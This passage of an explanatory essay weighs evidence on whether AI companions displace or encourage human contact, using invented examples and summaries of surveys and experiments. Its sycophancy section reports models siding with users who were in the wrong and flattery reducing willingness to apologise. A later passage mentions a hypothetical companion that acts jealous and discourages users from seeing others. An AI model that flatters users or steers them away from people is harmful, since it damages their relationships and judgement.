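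In the harmful case, a slightly stronger habit, adding three-quarters of K to Ana's use instead of half, would make her time with AI keep growing until she ran out of free hours or of friends to lose. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argue that strong addiction needs a large effect of past use on present use, and that this can make some levels of use unstable. From such a level, a small change can lead to heavy use or to none. Of two people who start out much alike, one could end up chatting every evening while the other deletes the app.

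### When a habit is harmful

Becker and Murphy call an addiction "rational" if it is part of a consistent plan to do as well as possible over a lifetime. On their account, Ana could foresee every row of the table and still choose the companion, perhaps because she finds company tiring. She would be worse off if somebody took it away, even though her friends might think she was hooked. The theory also predicts that if the provider announced it would start charging next year, she would cut back now to avoid forming a habit that would be expensive to keep.

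Someone with a self-control problem makes a plan and then breaks it. Ana might decide on Monday to chat for 20 minutes a night, but then chat for an hour every night and regret it each morning. She would be better off if she could commit to a limit in advance. The philosopher Jon Elster criticised theories like Becker and Murphy's partly because many addicts are torn about what they do and want more control over it, which is hard to explain if they are following a consistent plan.

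Ana could also make a mistake without feeling any temptation. In the example, a weekly hour with AI reduces her human contact by 15 minutes at first and by 30 minutes in the long run. If she judged by the first few weeks, she would see only half of the long-run reduction.

The table would look the same in all of these cases, so a fall in human contact doesn't by itself show that the user is worse off. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) separates habit from self-control problems in social media use, based on a 2020 experiment with roughly 2,000 American adults. Some participants were paid to cut down for a while, and they continued to use social media less after the payments stopped, which is evidence of habit. Others could set limits on their own future screen time, and their use fell substantially. Someone following a consistent plan would not need such limits. The economists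 estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. They also found that people paid little attention to how habits form and were only partly aware of their own lack of control.

The closest AI study to the payment test is the Stanford ban on ChatGPT. Participants reported using AI less after the ban, but their usage records didn't confirm this. Zhao and colleagues also found no significant difference in problematic use two weeks after the ban. No trial of AI companions seems to have offered users a way to limit their future use, so it is unclear how much of their time with companions people would rather spend another way.

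### Four surveys in a year

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed people for a year without asking them to change what they did. The following details come from Hedrih (2026), *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. The 2,149 participants came from Britain (50%), the United States (28%), Canada (14%) and Australia (8%), and were 40 years old on average. Every four months, Folk and Dunn asked participants how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as regular conversation, companionship or advice on life decisions. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had done so.

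The survey data are consistent with a cycle between isolation and chatbot use. People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes by the next, and people who increased their social use tended to feel more isolated four months later.

Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question. They also used a broader measure of how socially connected people felt, and on that measure they found a link in only one direction. People who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but those who used chatbots more did not become significantly less connected.

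Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that social connection is part of people's more stable self-image, so she would expect only subtle changes. This is plausible, and the example of Ana supports it, since her social capital falls by only 3% in the first four months even though it will eventually halve. But a researcher with two measures of loneliness has two chances to find an effect, and a single question is noisier than a full scale. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and urge caution.

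Something else could have caused people both to use chatbots more and to feel less connected. Someone slowly becoming depressed might start talking to a chatbot in March and feel cut off from friends by July, but would have felt just as cut off without the chatbot. Folk and Dunn checked for major life events, such as moving house, a breakup or becoming a parent. None of these was followed by more chatbot use, even though people felt less connected after a breakup. Sudden upheavals are therefore an unlikely explanation, but a gradual decline in health or mood is still possible.

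Average social use hardly changed over the year. If most users had been in the early months of a growing habit, like Ana in the table, the average should have risen. It could have stayed flat because most people had already settled into a routine, or because some used chatbots more while others lost interest. Only 979 people answered all four surveys, so those whose use changed most may have dropped out.

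Other studies that follow people over time also find links in both directions. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis in which Dong and colleagues combined 21 papers and found that chatbot use was associated with more loneliness, and loneliness with more chatbot use.

Chatbots might make people lonelier partly by reducing their confidence with others. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. Those who felt more supported by chatbots were slightly more anxious about social situations at the next survey, and the more anxious students were lonelier at the one after. Multiplying these two associations gives an increase in loneliness of about 0.04 SD for each SD of support. But students who felt more supported were also less lonely at the next survey, by about 0.9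 points on an eight-question scale for each SD of support. Chatbots might both comfort these students and make them warier of people, and a study that measured only loneliness would show just the net effect.

### Character.AI users a year later

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Americans who already used Character.AI by choice, about half of them for more than a year. About 12 months later, 439 of the 1,182 answered again. The researchers scored how intensively people used the app based on how long they chatted each day, how much the app had become part of their routine, and how sorry they would be to lose it.

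Heavy users tended to stay heavy. Someone 1 SD above average in intensity at the start was about 0.43 SD above average a year later. Heavy users were also more likely to become more personal with the chatbots and to use them for company. Among the 331 people who still used chatbots, the number who described them in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

A growing habit would produce this pattern, but lasting differences in taste could also produce much of it. A fan of interactive fiction may enjoy Character.AI as much in the second year as in the first. And 108 of the 439, about a quarter, had stopped using chatbots. The average score for daily chatting time also fell from 2.69 in the first survey to 2.24 in the second, on a scale where 2 means 10 to 30 minutes and 3 means 31 to 60. Part of that fall is because lighter users were more likely to answer the second survey. Still, there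 is no sign in these figures that the typical user was spending more and more time on the app.

At the second survey, people who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with others in person. The difference was 0.17 SD for each SD of intensity, 0.15 SD for telling chatbots personal things and 0.14 SD for using them as companions. Well-being was about 0.14 SD lower for each SD less time people spent with others. Multiplying the two associations gives only about 0.02 SD for the effect chatbots might have on well-being by keeping people apart.

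Zhang and colleagues interpret this as displacement, but they asked about in-person time only in the second survey, so they can't show that it fell. The same link between chatbots and time alone would appear if some users saw people for half an hour a day in both years and chatted with bots every evening, while others saw people for three hours a day in both years and rarely opened the app. A shy person who has always had few friends may have more evenings free for Character.AI.

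The timing also gives little support to displacement. If chatbot use weakens people's social lives, heavy use in the first year should predict lower well-being in the second. But after the researchers controlled for initial well-being and second-year use, first-year use had no significant direct link with later well-being. They also estimated people's use at points between the two surveys. The closer the estimate was to the first survey, the weaker its link with later well-being. This could be because only recent use matters, or because people use chatbots more while they are unhappy.

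The 63% of participants who did not return add more doubt. Most had left Prolific, the website used for recruitment, so the researchers could not invite them back. Those who did return had started out less happy and more often single, but also less intensive in their use, so the direction of the bias is hard to guess. Zhang and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction, which works best with a variable that affects whether people reply but is unrelated to their social lives. They included the number of tasks each person had completed on Prolific, but this may be related to social life, since people who fill in many online surveys may also spend more time at home.

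### Wanting more and liking it less

Experiments can separate the effect of a companion from the tastes of the people who choose one. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how relationship-seeking an AI was. In an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, they found a pattern of internal calculations that went with warm, relationship-seeking replies. They added or subtracted this pattern at different strengths to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. Users could not change a version's manner through conversation, though they often can when a chatbot's personality comes from written instructions.

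The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed their emotions and personal lives, and the other half debated government policy. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. Their desire for AI companionship did not fade in the same way. People who had talked to a warm version were on average 6 points sadder each week when the conversations ended, and at the end of the month they were about 6 points more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. A single session with a warm version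 had no such effect, so the effect seems to require repeated use.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship were all highest with a moderately warm version of the AI, and lower with the warmest. With most addictive drugs, by contrast, a larger dose usually makes dependence worse.

To estimate how many people showed early signs of dependence, Kirk and colleagues tracked whether each person's liking for the AI and sadness at parting from it rose or fell over the month. They found that 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less, but about a quarter would have fallen into this group by chance if everyone's ratings had drifted at random. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern, a difference of about four percentage points. When a warm version was combined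 with emotional topics, one more person showed it for every 11.

Sadness rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. They may have been sorry that a pleasant, paid study was ending. When the researchers offered them a chance to say goodbye to the AI, which took extra time, 44% accepted. The odds of accepting were about twice those in the single-session study, though the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

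Talking to a warm AI for a month had no measurable effect on people's health or social lives compared with talking to a cold one. The warm versions changed social health, a combined score for loneliness and connection with friends and family, by 0.04 SD relative to the cold versions, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.10. So making an AI friendlier doesn't seem to damage people's social lives within four weeks. But everyone in the comparison was talking to an AI, so the experiment can't show whether talking to one at all is harmful. People who discussed their feelings ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed politics.

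On Ana's two stocks, Kirk and colleagues found experimental evidence that using a friendly AI increases people's desire to use one again. But they measured intentions, which can be a poor guide to behavior. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, most people who answered a follow-up survey had stopped using Replika within a month.

### Counting symptoms of addiction

Psychologists distinguish relying on something from being addicted to it. According to *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026), use is problematic when people lose control over it, let it crowd out other parts of life, or carry on despite real harm. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night for reassurance may do none of these. Dolan describes a review of 12 studies of social robots and chatbots, in which Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues concluded that none of the studies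 establishes addiction or true psychological attachment. The review is not exhaustive, partly because the records of its original search were lost.

Some Reddit users describe signs of addiction to AI companions. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used software to search 248,830 posts in seven Reddit communities for accounts of life with an AI companion, and found 8,207. They looked for six signs of addiction, including distress after quitting, failed attempts to stop, and disruption of relationships and personal goals. In posts about romantic AI partners, the signs the software identified most often were using chats to manage mood (38%) and strong attachment (15%). Disruption of daily life came up more in posts about AI coaches (25%) and guardians (19%), which suggests that companions don't have to be romantic to disrupt users' lives.

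The posts show what can go wrong but not how often, because people whose chatbot use is uneventful have little reason to write about it. The researchers limited their sample from the Character.AI community, by far the largest, to popular posts, which probably favoured dramatic ones. They also inferred the symptoms from the text without diagnosing anyone.

Questionnaires reach quieter users, but dependence is hard to define in them. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, some scales may confuse emotional dependence with practical reliance, so a student who can't write an essay without ChatGPT could get a similar score to someone who can't sleep without saying goodnight to it. Most surveys also measure dependence and its supposed effects on the same day, so, as *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*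 points out, low well-being may have come before the dependence.

Two surveys suggest that dependence matters more than time. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that problematic use predicted loneliness, but the amount of use did not directly predict it. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older people in Guangzhou, China, who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, but that among the users, the more emotionally dependent were lonelier. If this holds up, counting hours won't identify most of the people a companion harms, though loneliness could equally cause dependence.

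### Asking whether AI took the place of people

Xiao (2026), in *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults*, surveyed 843 people aged 18 to 29 who had used a companion app such as Xingye or Maoxiang in the past three months. They rated how far they agreed with statements about AI displacing human contact, for example that chatting often with AI had led them to arrange fewer meetings in person. The average answer was 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, close to neither agreeing nor disagreeing.

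Heavier users agreed more strongly that their AI companion displaced contact with other people, and those who agreed more strongly were lonelier. In Xiao's statistical model, this perceived displacement accounted for about a third of the link between using a companion and feeling lonely. This indirect link was statistically significant only among people who define themselves at least moderately by their close relationships, who presumably have more to lose when they see others less.

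But respondents had to judge for themselves why they were seeing less of people, which is hard to do. The questions about use and displacement also both mention chatting with AI often, so anyone who agrees with one is likely to agree with the other. Xiao also asked how often people met friends or family face to face, and the answers correlated much more weakly with companion use (−0.11, compared with 0.44 for perceived displacement). The gap suggests that people who chat a lot may overestimate how much human company they have lost because of it, though a single question about meetings could also miss part of the loss.

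### How strong the circle could be

Researchers have evidence for each step in the cycle, but from different groups of people. The French and Stanford trials show that AI use can reduce human contact within weeks. Folk and Dunn found that lonelier people later turned to chatbots more, and Kirk and colleagues found that repeated use of a warm AI increased the wish for more. Nobody has yet followed the same people through the whole cycle, recording both their AI use and their actual contact with others at each step.

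Even if chatbot use increases isolation and isolation increases chatbot use, the feedback between them may be small. Suppose that a rise of 1 SD in chatbot use makes people 0.1 SD more isolated four months later, and that a rise of 1 SD in isolation increases chatbot use by 0.1 SD four months after that. After eight months, this feedback has added only 0.01 SD to the original rise in use. Its long-term effect depends mostly on how long habits and isolation last. If half of each carries over from one four-month period to the next, the feedback eventually makes a lasting rise in use only 4% larger. If four-fifths carries over, it makes the rise a third larger. If nine-tenths carries over, use and isolation keep increasing without limit.

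The surveys don't suggest that typical users are in that last situation. Social chatbot use stayed flat over the year Folk and Dunn studied, and a quarter of the Character.AI users who replied had given up chatbots. A slow drift like Ana's is harder to rule out. After a year, she spends half an hour less each week with people, which is too little to show up on a survey question whose answers run from "less than 10 minutes per day" to "more than 3 hours". Zhang and colleagues recommend surveying people at least three times or recording their behaviour continuously. To detect displacement, researchers would also have to measure in-person contact from the start, ideally before people first try a companion.

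## Practice, encouragement and introductions to other people

An AI companion could also bring people together. Ana might use it to rehearse a difficult conversation, become less nervous around strangers or calm down after a quarrel. It might encourage her to call a friend, introduce her to somebody new or save her time on chores. Even infrequent benefits could matter, since one extra three-hour dinner every five months would make up for the roughly 8 minutes of socialising a week that a short daily chat might displace.

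But a chat leads to more human contact only if something else happens afterwards.

| What the AI does | What has to happen next | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearses a hard conversation | Ana has the real conversation and uses what she practised | The AI gives in more easily than a person would |
| Eases social anxiety | She goes to places she used to avoid | She feels at ease only with the AI |
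| Calms her after a quarrel | She contacts the other person while she is still calm | The AI takes her side, or she no longer feels the need to talk |
| Prompts her to contact a friend | She does so, and the friend responds | She ignores the prompt or has nobody to call |
| Introduces her to someone | They meet, then meet again | One of them loses interest |
| Saves her time on chores | She spends the time with people | She spends it on a screen |

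The evidence is strongest for practice, because some trials observed participants talking with another person after they had practised and found that they behaved differently. Those trials didn't measure how often participants saw people in the following months. The direct evidence that companions increase human contact comes mostly from users' own reports.

### Rehearsing an argument

Ordinary language models are poor partners for practising an argument because they give in too soon. When researchers asked one to play an angry person, it began offering solutions early, even if the user had proposed none. *Rehearsal* (2023) describes a program that estimates, after each message, how close the dispute is to a resolution. The character it plays softens only when the user has done something that should help.

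The researchers tested the program on 40 American adults. Everyone watched a four-minute video about resolving conflict and received a list of strategies, and half also practised with the program. All 40 then argued by text with a researcher who didn't know which of them had practised. Those who had practised appealed to the two sides' interests 3.0 times on average, compared with 1.5 times for the others, and proposed solutions about twice as often. They used threats and other shows of power once on average, compared with 2.9 times for the others.

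The differences are large, but the dispute was invented and the test came soon after the training. The researcher also followed a rule of retaliating against hostile messages and yielding to repeated cooperation, which a real opponent may not do. Afterwards, the people who had practised rated themselves as more inclined to force their way than the others did, although they had done so less in the chat. Users' ratings of their own social skills may therefore not reliably reflect how they behave.

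### Why feedback matters

Many people care about a friend's troubles but respond badly. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) found in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* that people who described themselves as empathetic were no better at expressing empathy. If practice could help people express it better, friends might be better company for one another.

The researchers asked 968 Americans to comfort an AI playing someone with a problem, such as a lost job or a death in the family. Each person had three four-minute text conversations. Between conversations, some received comments from an AI coach, some watched two short instructional videos, some had both and some had neither. With practice alone, 2.9% improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 9.0% with the videos, 21.6% with the coach and 26.3% with both. The coach led people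 to ask more questions and give less unwanted advice, with both changes larger than half a standard deviation.

*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) also found that feedback helped, preventing a decline in empathy in a study of 94 novice counsellors who practised on simulated patients. Neither result shows that the benefit carries over to conversations with people. Kumar and colleagues' participants comforted only an AI, and another language model scored their messages, though human raters also tended to find the coached style more empathetic.

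An ordinary companion gives Ana little of this training. She usually talks about her own day, so the companion does the comforting, and it doesn't tell her how she could have listened better. In UBC's experiment, students expressed far less empathy towards the chatbot than towards one another. Few people seem to choose a companion for practice. In *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions*, only 4 of 59 Replika users said they had wanted to improve their social skills or learn about themselves.

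Grohol (2026), in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, suggests that a romantic chatbot could help people practise communicating and setting boundaries. But he warns that its users might come to see a human partner's competing needs as abnormal.

### From a chatbot to a real conversation

Lynn Koegel, who studies autism at Stanford University, says in Stanford HAI's *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* (2025) that many studies show autistic students getting better at a computer program without showing that they improve in real life. Her team built a chatbot called Noora and tested whether its lessons carried over to real life. Noora makes a remark, such as a complaint about a stressful job, and the user replies. Noora then grades the reply and suggests a better one if needed.

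*Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults* (Koegel, Ponder and colleagues) reports a trial with 30 autistic people aged 11 to 35. Half were asked to answer ten remarks a day from the chatbot Noora, five days a week for four weeks, and the rest were put on a waiting list. Before and after, each participant had a 20-minute video call with a specialist, who gave them at least five openings to express sympathy or shared pleasure. In nearly all the final calls, the specialist didn't know whether the participant had used Noora. The share of openings that received an empathetic reply rose from 17% to 51% in the Noora group, and from 29% to 31% in the waiting group.

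The Noora group started lower, so it had more room to improve. More seriously, the software malfunctioned, and the researchers replaced the first ten people assigned to Noora with new recruits, so two-thirds of the final group were not randomly assigned. The groups ended 20 points apart, which could be chance with only 15 people in each, but the difference in how much they improved was statistically significant.

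The skill was also narrow, since "Bummer" counted as a suitable response to bad news. Someone who used to say nothing might well get on better with colleagues after learning to reply like this, but the researchers didn't measure whether participants made friends or talked to people more.

*Stanford scientists’ AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show* (Dolan, 2026) also describes a second study that was closer to daily life. Three autistic interns at a hospital started using Noora at different times, which makes it harder to attribute their progress to a general change at work. Job coaches slipped remarks into brief conversations, such as mentioning a mistake. One intern responded with empathy about half the time before starting Noora and 75% to 100% of the time afterward. The other two also improved.

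These results are encouraging for a program that teaches a specific skill to people who want to learn it. They are much weaker evidence about open-ended chat, which had no measurable effect on relationships in Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial.

### Becoming less afraid of people

Therapists often treat social anxiety with exposure, in which people repeatedly face situations they fear until the fear weakens. Many people avoid the treatment because the first steps are unpleasant. More might begin if they could start with a simulated stranger instead of a real one.

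Research on virtual reality provides some evidence that this kind of practice can work. *Virtual reality in treatment of psychological disorders*, a review, describes two trials in which exposure in virtual reality reduced social anxiety about as much as exposure in real life. In one of them, the improvement lasted at least six months. In a third trial, both methods helped, but real-life exposure brought broader improvements, including less fear of being judged badly.

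The tests with language models are much smaller. *VChatter* (2025) reports that ten socially anxious people felt less anxious and isolated after simulated exposure with AI characters, and became less inclined to avoid social situations. *Explore LLM-enabled Tools to Facilitate Imaginal Exposure Exercises for Social Anxiety* (2026) describes a chatbot that guides people through imagining a situation they fear, and reports what 19 users and five therapists said about its benefits and limits. These studies suggest that the idea is workable, but they are too small to show how well it works or whether users go out more.

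Exposure works because people feel afraid and discover that they can cope. A companion that is always kind doesn't frighten anyone, so Ana could talk to it every night and still dread parties. Grohol similarly distinguishes using a companion as a bridge to people from using it to retreat from them. He cites a review of earlier internet use which found that online contact could deepen isolation among people who already found company threatening.

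*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* is consistent with a retreat from other people but doesn't establish one. Among its 1,200 students in China, each additional SD of perceived chatbot support was associated with social anxiety about 0.16 SD higher eight weeks later, after adjusting for earlier anxiety. That is roughly 2 points on a 0-to-80 scale, and the association appeared in both intervals between the three surveys.

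But average anxiety fell by 7 points between the first and second surveys, so students who felt supported by chatbots probably became less anxious too, though by less than other students. Some may also have turned to chatbots because they found people difficult. The study didn't measure how much time they spent with other people, so it can't show that chatbots reduced it.

Data on the same students' loneliness give some support to the idea that chatbots can help people connect with others. Between the second and third surveys, feeling supported by chatbots predicted lower loneliness among students who had plenty of support from family and friends. There was no significant link among students with little such support, or in the whole sample between the first and second surveys. A chatbot's advice to talk to someone may help only people who already have someone they can turn to.

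### After a quarrel

Suppose Ana has quarrelled with her sister and is too angry to call. Half an hour with an AI companion might calm her down and help her see her sister's side, and she could then call to apologise. But if the companion tells her she did nothing wrong, she may feel just as calm and wait for her sister to apologise.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that AI models often take the user's side. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. In 51% of cases on average, the models replied that the writer was not at fault.

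The researchers then asked 800 people to recall a conflict from their own lives and discuss it with an AI. They randomly gave each person either a flattering version, which endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do, or one that didn't flatter. On a 7-point scale, those who had talked to the flattering AI were afterwards about half a point (10%) less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends, and about one point more convinced that they had been right. This may be partly because the flattering AI mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

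People trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again, so Ana might choose the companion least likely to help her make up with her sister. In the published version (2026), Cheng and colleagues report three experiments with a total of 2,405 people, and again find that flattery made people less willing to repair a conflict.

Everyone in the experiment talked to an AI, so the difference may have arisen because flattery made people less willing to make amends or because the less flattering AI made them more willing. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that in a related experiment, in which people read about someone else's dispute, the less flattering AI had instructions to be critical but polite. Such an AI could well prompt an apology that would not otherwise have happened. To find out, researchers would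 need to include a group that thought about the conflict without AI and check who actually apologised.

### Encouragement and reminders

Most of the evidence that companions encourage people to spend time with others comes from asking users. The best-known survey is *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024). In late 2021, Maples and colleagues asked 1,006 students who had used Replika for more than a month how it had affected their relationships with people, then sorted the written answers by theme.

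The researchers reported separately on 30 students who said that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. Among the other 976, 23% described more or better contact with people, which the researchers call stimulation, and 8% described displacement. Among the 30, the figures were 37% and 13%. One participant said Replika's advice made it easier to handle stress in a relationship.

About three times as many students reported stimulation as displacement, which is a fair point in favor of companions, but 69% of the main group reported neither. If all of that 69% had experienced one of these effects without reporting it, the true figure would be 77% for displacement or 92% for stimulation. The survey excluded students who had given up Replika within a month, and students who liked Replika may have been more willing to spend up to an hour answering questions. Replika has also changed a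 great deal since 2021, when it combined an early language model with scripted conversations.

A companion could encourage contact more directly by reminding people to call someone. Axios describes ElliQ, a talking robot for older adults that reminds its users to connect with other people, exercise and take their medication. Its maker, Intuition Robotics, says users interact with it about 50 times a day on average. That gives it many chances to suggest a phone call, but the figure doesn't measure how often users contact other people.

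A reminder should help most when Ana has a friend she would like to call but keeps putting it off. It can't help if she has lost touch with everyone, and she may start to ignore reminders after getting many of them. The maker could cheaply test whether reminders help by switching them off for a random half of its users and, with users' permission, comparing the two groups' calls and visits.

### Introductions

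If Ana tells her AI companion that she likes chess, it could suggest a neighbour who also plays. She and the neighbour would both have to agree to share their details, find a time to play and enjoy the first game enough to arrange another.

In the UBC experiment, students became less lonely after texting a randomly chosen classmate. This is good evidence that an introduction can help, although AI had no part in pairing them. Software could easily make random pairings too. Matching people who have something in common might work better, but the students' results suggest that even a random introduction can help more than a very sympathetic chatbot. However, the students had a reason to keep texting, and people who get a suggestion on their phone might not.

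AI might also make a first meeting less daunting. In *Investigating “Another Me” digital twin technology*, Yamasato, Takayama and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 young adults in Japan who got nervous talking to strangers. Half watched a video in which an avatar with their own face and voice chatted with the avatar of the person they were about to meet. The rest watched the avatars of two strangers. Everyone then had a ten-minute video call with one of the researchers.

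The main measure was the change in heart rate from before to after the call, which didn't differ significantly between the two groups. People who had seen their own avatar reported less anxiety and more willingness to talk, but the researchers treated these results as exploratory and didn't test them formally. The study also couldn't show whether the video leads to more meetings, because the researchers had already arranged a call for everyone.

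### Time saved on chores

AI could increase human contact indirectly by freeing up time. If it saves Ana an hour a week on forms, shopping and travel plans, she can spend that hour with other people.

Someone who gains free time would probably spend little of it socialising. If everyone responded to extra leisure like the young men Aguiar and colleagues studied, the average American would spend only three or four minutes of an extra hour a week with other people. The gain could be larger for someone who has friends to see but little time to see them, such as the parent of a small child.

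The Stanford ban also gives little support to this idea, since people saw others more without AI assistants and didn't work significantly longer.

### Companions for two, or for more

Most companion apps are built for one-to-one conversation. The chats are usually about the user's feelings and can go on for as long as the user likes. Knox and colleagues note that XiaoIce's developers explicitly optimised it for engagement. They also describe a worse possibility, in which a companion acts jealous and discourages its user from seeing other people.

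Noora, ElliQ's reminders and the Japanese avatars all involve a third person. Users practise responding to other people's feelings with Noora, ElliQ suggests contacting someone, and the avatar video shows the person the viewer is about to meet. Koegel told Scientific American, in *For Autistic People, AI Companions Offer Promise and Risks*, that her team wants to make conversation with people easier and isn't trying to create a friend or companion. Noora's remarks come from a fixed list of about 330, so users can't turn it into a confidant.

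That restriction probably makes Noora safer but less appealing to someone who wants company. A lonely person may talk to a friendly companion every evening but use a training program only twice. The most useful design might therefore be a companion that people enjoy talking to and that regularly directs them to other people. Researchers could compare it with an otherwise identical companion that never mentions other people, and count how often each group of users meets friends.

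Such a companion would also affect people who never chose to use it. If it encourages Ana to tell it about a friend's troubles so it can advise her on what to say, the friend may reasonably object.

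## Effects on friends, families and communities

If Ana stays in with her AI companion, the friend she would have met for dinner has to find someone else or eat alone. Economists call this a spillover, an effect on other people that someone doesn't take into account when making a choice. Ana considers only whether she would enjoy the dinner or the chat more, and she may not know that her friend was about to call.

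If Ana spends an evening with a chatbot instead of visiting someone, how much that person loses depends on who else is free. A person with ten friends nearby can usually ring another one, but an elderly uncle whose only regular visitor is Ana spends the evening alone. Ana's chatbot use could also benefit some people. A sister who has spent years listening to her troubles at midnight could be glad that Ana now takes some of them to a chatbot, and she might enjoy their other conversations more.

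### An invented town

When many people make the same choice, these small losses can add up to a large change. Suppose everyone in a town decides each evening whether to go out or stay in. In this example, which uses invented numbers, going out is worth 10x − 2, where x is the share of people who go out. Its value rises with x because company is easier to find when more people are out, and the 2 is subtracted for the trouble of getting there. Staying in is worth 2 whatever the others do, so going out is better when x is above 0.4.

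If half the town goes out at the start, going out is worth 3 to each person and staying in is worth 2. Some of those at home notice and join in, which makes going out better still. Eventually everyone goes out, and going out is worth 8 to each person.

A free AI companion then raises the value of staying in to 4, so going out is better only when x is above 0.6. If half the town goes out at the start, those people get 3 but could get 4 at home. Some of them stop going, which makes evenings out worse for the rest, and eventually everyone stays in and gets 4. That is twice what an evening at home used to be worth, but half of what people would have ended up with if there were no companion.

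Suppose 50 of 100 residents go out, and one of them switches to her AI companion. She gains 1 point, but the share going out falls from 0.50 to 0.49, so the 49 who still go out lose 0.1 points each, or 4.9 in total. They are unlikely to notice such small losses, and the resident who switched has no reason to consider this spillover.

The companion doesn't harm every town. People gain in a town where everyone already stayed in, because their evenings are now worth 4 instead of 2. If everyone already went out, they still do, because going out is worth 8 and staying in only 4, but their habit is more fragile. The share of them who could stop going out before it made sense for the others to follow has fallen from 60% to 40%.

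Removing the AI companion wouldn't necessarily undo the damage. Once everyone stays home, the first person to go out finds nobody there and gets −2. People would therefore still stay home without the companion, and an evening at home would be worth only 2.

The result also depends on the companion improving only evenings at home. If it also made each outing 2 points better, perhaps because people had practised talking or found someone to meet, going out would be worth 10x. The threshold would return to 0.4, and a town that started with half its people going out would end up with everyone going out and getting 10 points each.

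### Social poverty traps

Economists studied this kind of decline long before AI companions existed. Antoci, Sacco and Vanin (2001), in *Economic Growth and Social Poverty*, modelled a population in which each person spends either more or less time on social activities. Those who choose less time use what they save to produce and consume private goods that take the place of company. Spending more time socially pays off when

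extra social time × value of each social hour > value of the private substitute

Antoci and his co-authors model the value of a social hour as T^β × C^γ, where β and γ are positive. T is the average time that people in the population spend socially, and C is the community's social capital (the ties, shared norms and trust built up by past social activity). They assume that people gradually copy whichever choice is working better.

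Everyone ends up spending more time socially when there is plenty of social capital, and everyone turns to private goods when there is very little. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on how many people are sociable at the start. Whenever the sociable outcome can sustain itself, everyone is better off in it than in the private one, which Antoci and some of his later co-authors call a "social poverty trap".

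Like Ana's friendships, a community's social capital weakens when people don't use it. In the invented town, clubs and cafés could close for lack of customers, reducing the benefit of going out from 10x − 2 to 8x − 2. With the companion available, the threshold would then rise from 0.6 to 0.75. People who stay in this year would make it harder for the town to recover next year.

Whether a community can escape the trap of low sociability depends on how much social capital remains. With enough left, everyone would be better off immediately if they all became more sociable together, and the only obstacle is that nobody wants to go first. With less, becoming more sociable would leave people worse off for a while, so they would need patience or some concern for later generations. In the worst case, social capital wears away faster than even a fully sociable population can rebuild it.

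In this model, an AI companion would be a better private substitute for company. Antoci and colleagues assume that the private good is a perfect substitute, which they admit is optimistic, and people can still end up worse off. So AI companions could do harm even if they were good company and didn't fool their users. The model's other main result, that the economy grows as people replace friends with things they buy, applies less well to a free companion.

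Technology can also help people socialise. *The Solaria Syndrome* (Antoci, Sabatini and Sodini, 2010) adds steady technical progress to a model in which people need both material and relational goods, and can use material goods to make up for a lack of company. In this model, the best outcomes occur when technology and social capital both favour the same kind of good at the expense of the other. But technology and social capital can also balance each other, so that private and social life both grow. The published version (2012) concludes that technology may then play a crucial role in "socially sustainable" growth.

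### How online contact can break the trap

The same three economists later studied what happens when people can also meet online. In *Online and offline social participation and social poverty traps* (Antoci, Sabatini and Sodini, 2014), each person can withdraw from social life, see people only face to face, or combine face-to-face meetings with online networks. The numbers in this table are invented but satisfy all the model's assumptions.

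| What a person gets | If everyone else withdraws | If everyone else meets only face to face | If everyone else also uses online networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraws | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Meets people only face to face | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Also uses online networks | 3 | 5 | 7 |

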